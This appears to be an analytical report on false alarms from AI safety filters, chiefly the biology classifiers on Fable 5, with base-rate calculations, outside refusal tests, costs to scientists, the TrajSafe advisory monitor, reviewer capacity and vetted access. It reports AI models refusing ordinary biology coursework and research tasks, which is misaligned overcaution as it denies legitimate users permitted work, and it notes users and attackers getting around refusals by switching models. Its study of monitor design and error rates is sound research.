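In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the same formula to computer security. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, about a third of its alarms would be false at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and 98% at a rate of 0.1%. From studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson inferred that most operators have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false, though nobody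 had tested this in computer security. He also expected the problem to grow, because harmless records would probably multiply faster than intrusions. The same could easily happen with agents.

Axelsson had in mind a human guard, who can learn to ignore an unreliable alarm. Many AI monitors stop or divert a run automatically, so a monitor with low precision disrupts users' runs with false alarms they can't ignore.

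### How false stops add up over a run

Now suppose a monitor judges each step separately and has a chance f of wrongly stopping the run at any harmless step. If its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless run of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Steps in the run | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

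If a single alarm stops a run, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 would stop most runs of 1,000 harmless steps. To stop only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 100,000.

Assuming that errors are independent gives only a rough estimate, because real errors are correlated. If the name of a virus sets off the monitor at one step, the name will probably still be in the record at the next step and could set it off again. In an extreme case, the monitor might flag every step of one project in 1,000 and no steps of the others. Its average error rate would still be 0.1% per step. It would stop only 0.1% of runs, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent, but the flagged project could not go ahead at all.

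The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) quotes a bug report about the newly released Claude Fable 5 by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that a safety filter sent his first message to a weaker model in essentially every session, including one where he typed only a greeting. The agent had not yet opened any of his files.

The same error rate disrupts far fewer runs when it applies to whole runs instead of single steps. A monitor that gives one verdict per run and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise a false alarm in one of every 100 such runs on average, whereas a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of steps would interrupt nearly every run of 1,000 steps. The Oxford benchmark's 10% allowance is also a share of runs.

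Axelsson made a similar change when he grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, this reduces false alarms from about ten a day to one. Precision stays the same because the number of intrusive items also falls tenfold, from 20 records to two events.

A monitor has to judge a run repeatedly to stop it in time, and each extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm. These errors will be strongly correlated, since each judgement covers mostly the same text. An operator can learn the false alarm rate per run only by testing the monitor on harmless runs as long as the real ones. A rate measured on 30-message records may greatly underestimate the rate for a week-long project.

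### The biology filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a provider deliberately accepting many false alarms. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives two reasons for going further: concern about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and the models' growing ability to carry out real scientific tasks. At launch, classifiers therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

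Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic expected many false positives, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that dangerous work is often hard to tell from ordinary research. Developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

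In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the change to help students, clinicians, and people who want to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. Requests it considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

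The same limits apply to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Life scientists can apply for vetted access to less restricted models.

The 85% reduction is measured in requests, so its effect on working scientists is unclear. If most biology questions come from patients and students, fallbacks could drop by 85% with hardly any change for a virologist. The figure also doesn't measure what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

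People disagree about these filters partly because they define mistakes differently. Anthropic divides requests into harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. It deliberately blocks the first two groups and, as a safety margin, some of the third. When the filter blocks a dual-use question from a virologist with a harmless project, it is working as intended, but the block is a false positive by the usual definition.

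This may explain why biologists complain of constant errors even though Anthropic, as of September 2026, describes biology as one of the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. The company cites those low rates to explain why it charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists was probably far higher. Even at 5%, a project of 20 sessions would have about a 64% chance of at least one fallback if the sessions were independent.

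### What outside tests found

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the filter blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, or 36%. The report names no author, so its value depends on its method, which it describes in some detail. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and sent each one to the model in a fresh Claude Code session. A script recorded whether each question returned an answer or an error, so the count did not depend on the tester's judgement. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions.

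| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The method is sound enough to show that the filter blocked ordinary coursework, such as a question about natural selection among giraffes. But the overall figure of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. They included virology and computer security, where blocks might be expected. Without those two, the filter blocked 32 of 90 questions, which is also 36%.

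A key finding in the report is that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but the samples are small, and a difference of four questions could be due to chance. The test was also run only once, around the launch, when Anthropic was blocking nearly all biology by design. It confirms how broad the filter was then but can't show how it has performed since August.

LatchBio, a company that sells biology software and builds benchmarks, provides better evidence about agents. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, after the narrowing, LatchBio ran its full set of biology tests on the model, for a total of 10,552 runs. The model refused every long task and nearly all therapeutics and biosecurity tasks. In one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

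LatchBio's long tasks require an agent to reach scientific conclusions from raw data without a prescribed method. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes a set of 21 such tasks, so a refusal rate of 100% may be based on few distinct tasks.

Most of the biosecurity refusals came immediately. In the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the agent had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these cases, the agent had opened a type of data file common in single-cell biology, and LatchBio suspects that the data set off the filter. That seems plausible, because Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A scientist can't prevent alarms set off by data just by wording the request carefully.

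Fable 5.1's refusals depended on the type of work and on the software around the model. It never refused work on model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write analysis software, but it often refused to interpret human genetic data, for example to assess how genes affect a person's response to a drug. On one benchmark, it refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but only 16.8% in Claude Code, although the tasks were the same. With Opus 5, the difference had mostly gone the other way. A false-positive rate measured in one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for another.

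LatchBio has an interest in fewer refusals because its customers want agents that do biology. The company also helped present BioSecBench-Refusal, a test in which Wintermute and colleagues measured refusals of routine tasks, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent. Neither set measures how often working scientists' own projects stop.

### What an interrupted run costs

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is lost work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a biomedical researcher describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work through the night before a deadline in August. A biology filter unexpectedly stopped it with a warning, which appeared again when the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. The researcher doesn't say how much work was lost or whether they missed the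 deadline.

How much a stop costs depends on whether the agent has saved its progress. Suppose again that each step has a 0.1% chance of a false stop, independently, and that the agent has to start over after every stop. To finish a run of n steps, it then has to take an average of

((1 − f)^(−n) − 1) / f

steps. For a run of 1,000 steps this comes to about 1,720, and for 3,000 steps about 19,000, more than six times the length of the run. If the agent could resume from the last step, it would need only about 1,001 and 3,003.

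Saving progress helps less if the same material sets off the filter again. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may be switched to the fallback model again while the original request is still in the conversation. Customers who use Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they have set one up, so a blocked request stops. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* adds that when one agent delegates work to others, a single blocked request can halt the whole job.

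When a fallback does work, the run continues on a weaker model. The loss can be small on short questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. The weaker model evidently answered most of the refused questions correctly.

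False alarms appear to hurt performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, the safeguards switched models partway through about 35% of the tasks. According to the same article, the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks with a switch and 22.8% on the rest. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not account for the whole gap. Still, Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so switching to a substitute should lower performance most on long scientific runs.

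The switch between models can also make the scientific record unclear. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A scientist who publishes an agent's analysis would have the same problem.

A filter that most customers barely notice can still rule out a model for one profession, and average scores hide this. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) counted every task that needed a fallback as a failure, which lowered Fable 5.1's score on the company's general index only from 67.87% to 66.85%. On a test of keeping software services running, where nearly three-quarters of tasks needed a fallback, the score dropped from 22.90% to 10.69%.

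The effect of delay is harder to measure. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In another project, the model did more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research. Scientists limited to a weaker model may lose some of that speed. But the tenfold figure comes from the company's own staff and covers only parts of the process. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the effort to speed up drug development depends on policy and operational bottlenecks. Saving a month in design therefore may not get a medicine to patients a month sooner.

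Researchers may also censor themselves by dropping a topic or describing it vaguely to avoid setting off a filter. No published study measures how often this happens, though the frustration that might cause it is easy to find. On the OpenAI forum, one researcher could not get a finished manuscript checked for spelling and asked how to stop the warnings. Self-censorship would also make monitors less effective, because vague descriptions are one of the few signs of concealment that analysts can look for, and they become less informative if honest scientists write them too.

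Some researchers switch to models with fewer safeguards. A virologist in Taiwan wrote in the same thread that OpenAI's policy was forcing them to switch to other services because their university had no institutional account to apply for vetted access through.

A researcher responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that can be fatal, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with the computational part of the design. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher continued with its design. OpenAI and Anthropic may have intended these restrictions, because the virus is dangerous. But the project went ahead, and neither company could monitor the rest of it.

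Researchers may lose little quality by moving to another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher compared models on a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it, and the refusal cost about half as much as a complete answer from DeepSeek. Four open-weight models answered. An expert colleague, who had also written the question, gave two of them 85%, compared with 75% for the older Opus 5. The ranking means little because it rests on one question and one grader, but the example shows why a biologist might switch. The researcher also found Claude's filters erratic. In the same week, Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

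These accounts come from people annoyed enough to write about the interruptions, so they can't be used to estimate how common such interruptions are. They do suggest that some false alarms leave a provider with less activity to monitor. When false alarms drive honest biologists away, the provider loses ordinary research traffic it needs to measure its false-positive rate.

Finally, someone has to review the flags, unless the provider acts on them automatically. If each of the 10,009 flags in the first calculation took ten minutes to review, reviewers would need about 1,670 hours, or 185 hours for every harmful run they found. Many reviewers would probably become less careful long before the end. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

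### Could one missed catastrophe outweigh the interruptions?

Anthropic argues that broad filters are justified because a missed attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, while a false alarm may ruin a scientist's week. The company says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The New York Times reports that Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the ambiguous biological cases it disclosed in September.

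A simple model shows how strong this argument can be. Let C be the average cost of stopping a harmless run and V the expected harm that stopping a harmful run prevents. Stopping every flagged run is worthwhile if

precision × V > (1 − precision) × C.

With nine correct flags and 10,000 false ones, the filter has a precision of 0.09%. It could still be worthwhile if V, the value of stopping a harmful run, is more than about 1,100 times C, the cost of a false stop. If a false stop costs $500, V must exceed roughly $560,000. For a catastrophe that would do a trillion dollars of damage, the filter meets that threshold if stopping a harmful run has even a 1-in-1.8-million chance of averting the catastrophe.

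The conclusion depends heavily on what C includes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the harmless runs would have produced a medical advance worth a billion dollars, and a false stop prevents it. That adds $100,000 to the average cost of a false stop, and the chance of averting a catastrophe now has to be about 1 in 9,000. Some of the work that filters interrupt, such as vaccine research, may also protect people against the catastrophe the filters are meant to prevent.

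V may also be smaller than it looks. Stopping a run prevents no harm if the user finishes the work with another model, as one operator in the Cisco Talos logs did after a refusal. The benefit comes only from withholding help that the attacker can't easily get elsewhere. If Fable 5 offers help that no other model can, as Anthropic believes, that benefit could be large, but it will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

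A small chance of disaster can't justify every restriction. If it could, a provider should block biology permanently on every model. Anthropic evidently doesn't go that far, since it narrowed the Fable 5 filter in August and lets weaker models answer many of the requests that Fable doesn't. How far to widen a filter should depend on how many more harmful runs the wider filter would catch and how many more harmless ones it would interrupt.

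To answer it, an operator would need at least these figures:

- the share of long research runs that are harmful
- recall and the false-positive rate per run, for each scientific field and length of run
- the time and results that scientists lose when a monitor stops or diverts a harmless run, including projects they never start
- how much more a harmful user could achieve with the blocked model than with the best alternative
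- how often attackers, and honest researchers, switch to another model after a refusal

None of these is public. The closest hint about the first is that Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts linked to adversarial states in 30 days of activity, but the company doesn't give the total number of research projects for comparison.

Anthropic has used both a broad and a narrower biology filter on Fable 5, so it could already publish a useful comparison of the two. It says it verified that the narrower filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall for either. If it published both recall figures alongside the 85% drop in fallbacks, outsiders could estimate how much protection, if any, it gave up to interrupt users less often.

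## What can be done when an alarm is uncertain?

In the last section's calculations, every flag stopped a run. But a false alarm that only adds a line to a log does far less harm than one that closes a laboratory's account. An operator that can't make its monitor more accurate can still make the monitor's mistakes less harmful.

### From a log entry to a closed account

The table lists seven responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

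| Response | What it can prevent | Can the operator undo it? | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nothing yet, but it adds evidence for later | Yes, by deleting the record | Some privacy |
| Ask about purpose | Misuse by people who give up or contradict themselves | Yes, once the user answers | A short interruption |
| Limit detail | The most dangerous part of the help | Yes, by supplying the rest later | An incomplete answer |
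| Redirect | Progress towards the suspected goal | Partly, since the agent has spent time on something else | Results that may answer the wrong question |
| Pause for human review | Further harm until a reviewer decides | Yes, apart from the lost time | Hours or days of waiting, and a stranger reading the work |
| Refuse | The agent's help with that request | Yes, if the user can appeal or try again | The answer, and sometimes the whole run |
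| Close the account | All further help through that account | Only if the company accepts an appeal | Access to the service and to past work |

The order can change with the circumstances. A user at the keyboard can answer a question in seconds, but the same question can halt an unattended agent all night. Limiting detail can do more damage than openly refusing if the agent doesn't say what it left out, because a scientist may then rely on an incomplete analysis. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, logging the action won't prevent the harm.

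Providers already reserve the right to use several of these responses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access even if it only suspects a violation.

### Matching the response to the doubt

The cost-benefit test from the last section also works for responses that prevent only part of the harm. If p is the probability that a flagged run is harmful, H the harm it would do if nobody intervened, e the share of H that a response prevents and c its cost to an honest user, the expected net benefit is

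p·e·H − (1 − p)·c.

The figures below are invented, with H set at $1 million. For each of the five responses, the last column gives a probability at which that response has the highest net benefit.

| Response | Share of harm prevented | Cost to an honest user | Best at, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0% | $0 | p = 0.001% |
| Ask about purpose | 20% | $5 | p = 0.01% |
| Limit detail | 60% | $100 | p = 0.1% |
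| Refuse | 80% | $500 | p = 1% |
| Close the account | 90% | $5,000 | p = 10% |

When p is 0.1%, limiting detail is worth about $500 per flag and refusing is worth about $300, while closing the account does roughly $4,100 more harm than good. A monitor that can only allow or refuse is therefore worth about $200 less per flag than one that can also limit detail.

Two people can agree on how likely an alarm is to be correct and still disagree about the response if they assume different values of H. If H is $1 billion instead of the table's $1 million, refusing is already the best of the five responses at p = 0.001%, where the table lists only a log entry. Much of the dispute over biology filters is probably about H.

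### TrajSafe, a monitor that gives advice

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor that chooses among the milder responses. It reads the conversation so far and the user's new message, then writes advice for the assistant that the user doesn't see. The assistant answers with that advice in its context. TrajSafe stays silent by default, but it can advise the assistant to add a caution, ask a question that reveals intent, limit the level or specificity of the answer, steer towards a safer aim, or refuse. It can't call a human reviewer or close an account.

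TrajSafe is a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained in two stages. It first learned the format and the range of actions from simulated conversations based on 50 malicious and 50 benign scenarios. In the second stage, it practised on 250 of each. A simulated user pursued a goal for up to five turns, and at each turn TrajSafe wrote two alternative pieces of advice. The conversation then continued separately from each, so that training could compare their consequences. The reward for a conversation was

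R = ½(1 − h) + ½s,

where h is another model's rating of how harmful the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and s measures restraint. For a benign goal, s is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes, and 0.3 × (T − n)/T if it intervenes in n of T turns. One unnecessary intervention in five turns therefore reduces s from 1 to 0.24. For a malicious goal, s is 0 without any intervention, 1 with one or two, and 0.3 lower for each one after that, down to a minimum of 0.

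Because s counts interventions regardless of severity, TrajSafe is penalized as much for an unnecessary question as for an unnecessary refusal, though an honest user would see a large difference between them. TrajSafe still ended up using questions and redirection more than refusal in malicious conversations.

The test used 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios that were not in TrajSafe's training data. The scenarios typically had about four steps. The table compares TrajSafe with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier, in the mode that reduced harm most. The classifier received the same history as TrajSafe, and when it flagged a message, the assistant received a standard warning.

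| Assistant | Malicious conversations with harmful help: no monitor | Classifier | TrajSafe | Benign conversations with a needless refusal: no monitor | Classifier | TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 29.5% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 53.4% | 15.1% |

TrajSafe added only one to four needless refusals among the 146 benign conversations, depending on the assistant. It also worked on tasks from AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, though less well. On those tasks, harmful help from Llama fell from 73.1% to 15.4% with TrajSafe and to 32.7% with the classifier. TrajSafe lengthened each turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds.

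A side test by Guo and colleagues shows that a mild false alarm can do little harm. TrajSafe intervened on about one in eight questions from MMLU, the exam questions that an outside tester had put to Fable 5. Llama could still answer after an intervention, and its accuracy dropped only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Most of the losses were in professional law and medicine, where TrajSafe sometimes treated an exam case as a real patient and advised deferring to a specialist. Scientists might well see more such errors than other users.

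These results don't establish that graded advice is better than a verdict. TrajSafe trained on scenarios from the same collections that supplied the malicious test cases, while the classifier didn't. The comparison also didn't include a monitor with the same training that could only allow or refuse. Having a wide range of responses was clearly not enough by itself. After only the first training stage, Llama still gave harmful help in 40.9% of malicious conversations, and a monitor that relied on prompting intervened in 94% or more of benign turns.

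Long agent runs would be a harder test. TrajSafe intervened in about 5% of benign turns. At that rate, it would give unneeded advice about 50 times in a run of 1,000 benign steps. Guo and colleagues tested only single-session text conversations with simulated users, and left tools and memory across sessions to future work. Users can also lie when asked about their purpose, and models in the Cisco Talos logs often accepted false answers.

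### How many alarms can people read?

Human reviewers can look for evidence that a model can't check, but their time is limited. Suppose 20 reviewers spend ten minutes on each alarm and read 36 a day each, or 720 in total. If the service hosts a million runs a day, the operator has to set the threshold so that the monitor flags at most 0.072% of them, even if many harmful runs score just below it. At the 10% false-alarm rate that the Oxford benchmark allows, the monitor would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, which would require nearly 2,800 reviewers.

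Pauses quickly become much longer when the monitor raises more alarms than reviewers can read. If it raises 1,000 alarms a day and reviewers read 720, the backlog reaches 8,400 after 30 days. A scientist whose run is paused then would wait nearly 12 days for a decision. An operator could release paused runs automatically after a day, but an attacker could then get past the pause by waiting.

A second model can read the alarms first and discard those it judges false. If it discards nine in ten false alarms and one in ten correct ones, the operator can lower the threshold until the first monitor flags about ten times as many runs, without giving people more alarms to read. This helps if the lower threshold catches more additional harmful runs than the second model discards. Reviewers can also read alarms in order of expected harm (p × H, the probability of harm times its severity) instead of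 probability alone, so that they see a 1% chance of a biological attack before a 50% chance of spam.

Reading more alarms won't help if the record is ambiguous, as it was in several of Anthropic's biological cases. The reviewer then needs evidence about the person, some of which a company can collect before any alarm.

### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards for customers they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security work. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a specialised family of models.

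| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response and checks on reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
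| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations | Mainline models for approved biology research |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Organisations and US academic laboratories | A specialised model for everyday scientific work |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | The same, with a stricter review | More capable models for frontier biology |

Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in all its tiers, and warns that filters may still block permitted work. It normally requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions with service agreements, permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. Rosalind Research customers pass a more demanding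 review than Rosalind Discovery customers, and get stronger models and lighter monitoring.

OpenAI also shifts some of the monitoring to its customers. An organisation with trusted access for biology must name someone to oversee insider threats and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. This is a sensible addition because a laboratory knows things about its staff and projects that don't appear in any record of an agent's work.

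Vetting helps by changing the base rate. In the invented example from the section on research workflows, a monitor flagged 505 projects, five of them harmful, so 1% of its flags were correct. Suppose vetting approves 450 of the 500 legitimate projects and mistakenly approves one of the harmful ones. Only about 0.2% of flags on approved projects are then correct. With the costs assumed earlier, refusing is still the best response to these flags, but it is worth only about $44 more per flag than limiting detail, so the provider could switch to the milder response at little cost. Of the 54 unapproved projects, four are harmful, or 7.4%, and the best response to a flag on one of them changes from refusing to closing the account. This leaves the 50 honest researchers without approval worse off than before vetting, even though their work is the same.

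Who those researchers are depends on the field. An independent security researcher can qualify for Defense Access with a government identity document, but cannot qualify for the offensive tiers. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to get Red Team Access. OpenAI's biology programmes are not open to individuals. Its offer for academic laboratories covers only US universities, so a foreign laboratory needs an institutional agreement, which the virologist in Taiwan quoted earlier did not have.

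Anthropic has moved more slowly in biology than in security. In August 2026 it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. At that time it had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its more capable Mythos models.

Vetting also needs reviewers, though an organisation goes through it once instead of at every alarm. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Some scientists may not know that they can apply. One reply in csernab's thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* on OpenAI's forum suggested that many users had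 heard of the company's programme for security research, and pointed out the separate form for biology.

### Holding back the model

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups developers' current practices into five kinds: filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring use, controlling access, and evaluating models before deployment. Developers use the evaluations to help decide whether and on what conditions to release a model, so a developer that considers its filters inadequate can decide not to release the model.

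Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, it had instead released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter.

Delaying the new model's release prevents people from misusing it through ordinary accounts, including for harmful tasks split into steps that no monitor would have caught. Anthropic can end the delay at any time. But every potential customer has to wait, though most would never have triggered an alarm, and the delay prevents less harm if a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. A company could shorten the wait for some customers by vetting them and giving them the model first. To know when its filters are good enough to release the model to everyone, it would have to measure their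 error rates on long runs.

### Who should decide?

Critics of gatekeeping can point to how much discretion the companies keep. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a security team's access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI may suspend a biology customer without a refund. A laboratory that has built a project around an agent could lose access through a decision that no outside body reviews. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its five biological cases, and that no legal guardrails would have protected the public if it had not. Either way, a private company is making decisions that a public authority would normally make under published rules.

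The best argument for strict limits is that they are easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter after two months, but no company can take back help that has already contributed to a weapon. OpenAI openly accepts "high friction" for some researchers in order to be cautious. David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at a non-profit security organisation, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments invest in safeguards and detection. He cites Anthropic's disruption of the five cases as evidence.

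Those cases are better evidence for investigation than for strict filters, because the biological classifier allowed the work in three of them. The argument from reversibility is stronger, but delaying a treatment also does irreversible harm if a patient dies waiting for it. The argument therefore supports strict limits mainly where the possible harm is enormous and the agent offers help that an attacker can't get elsewhere. Honest scientists will still run into those limits. Letting them appeal to a qualified biologist who answers within a day would address much of the critics' complaint without weakening the filter, but the appeals would have to come out of the same review budget.
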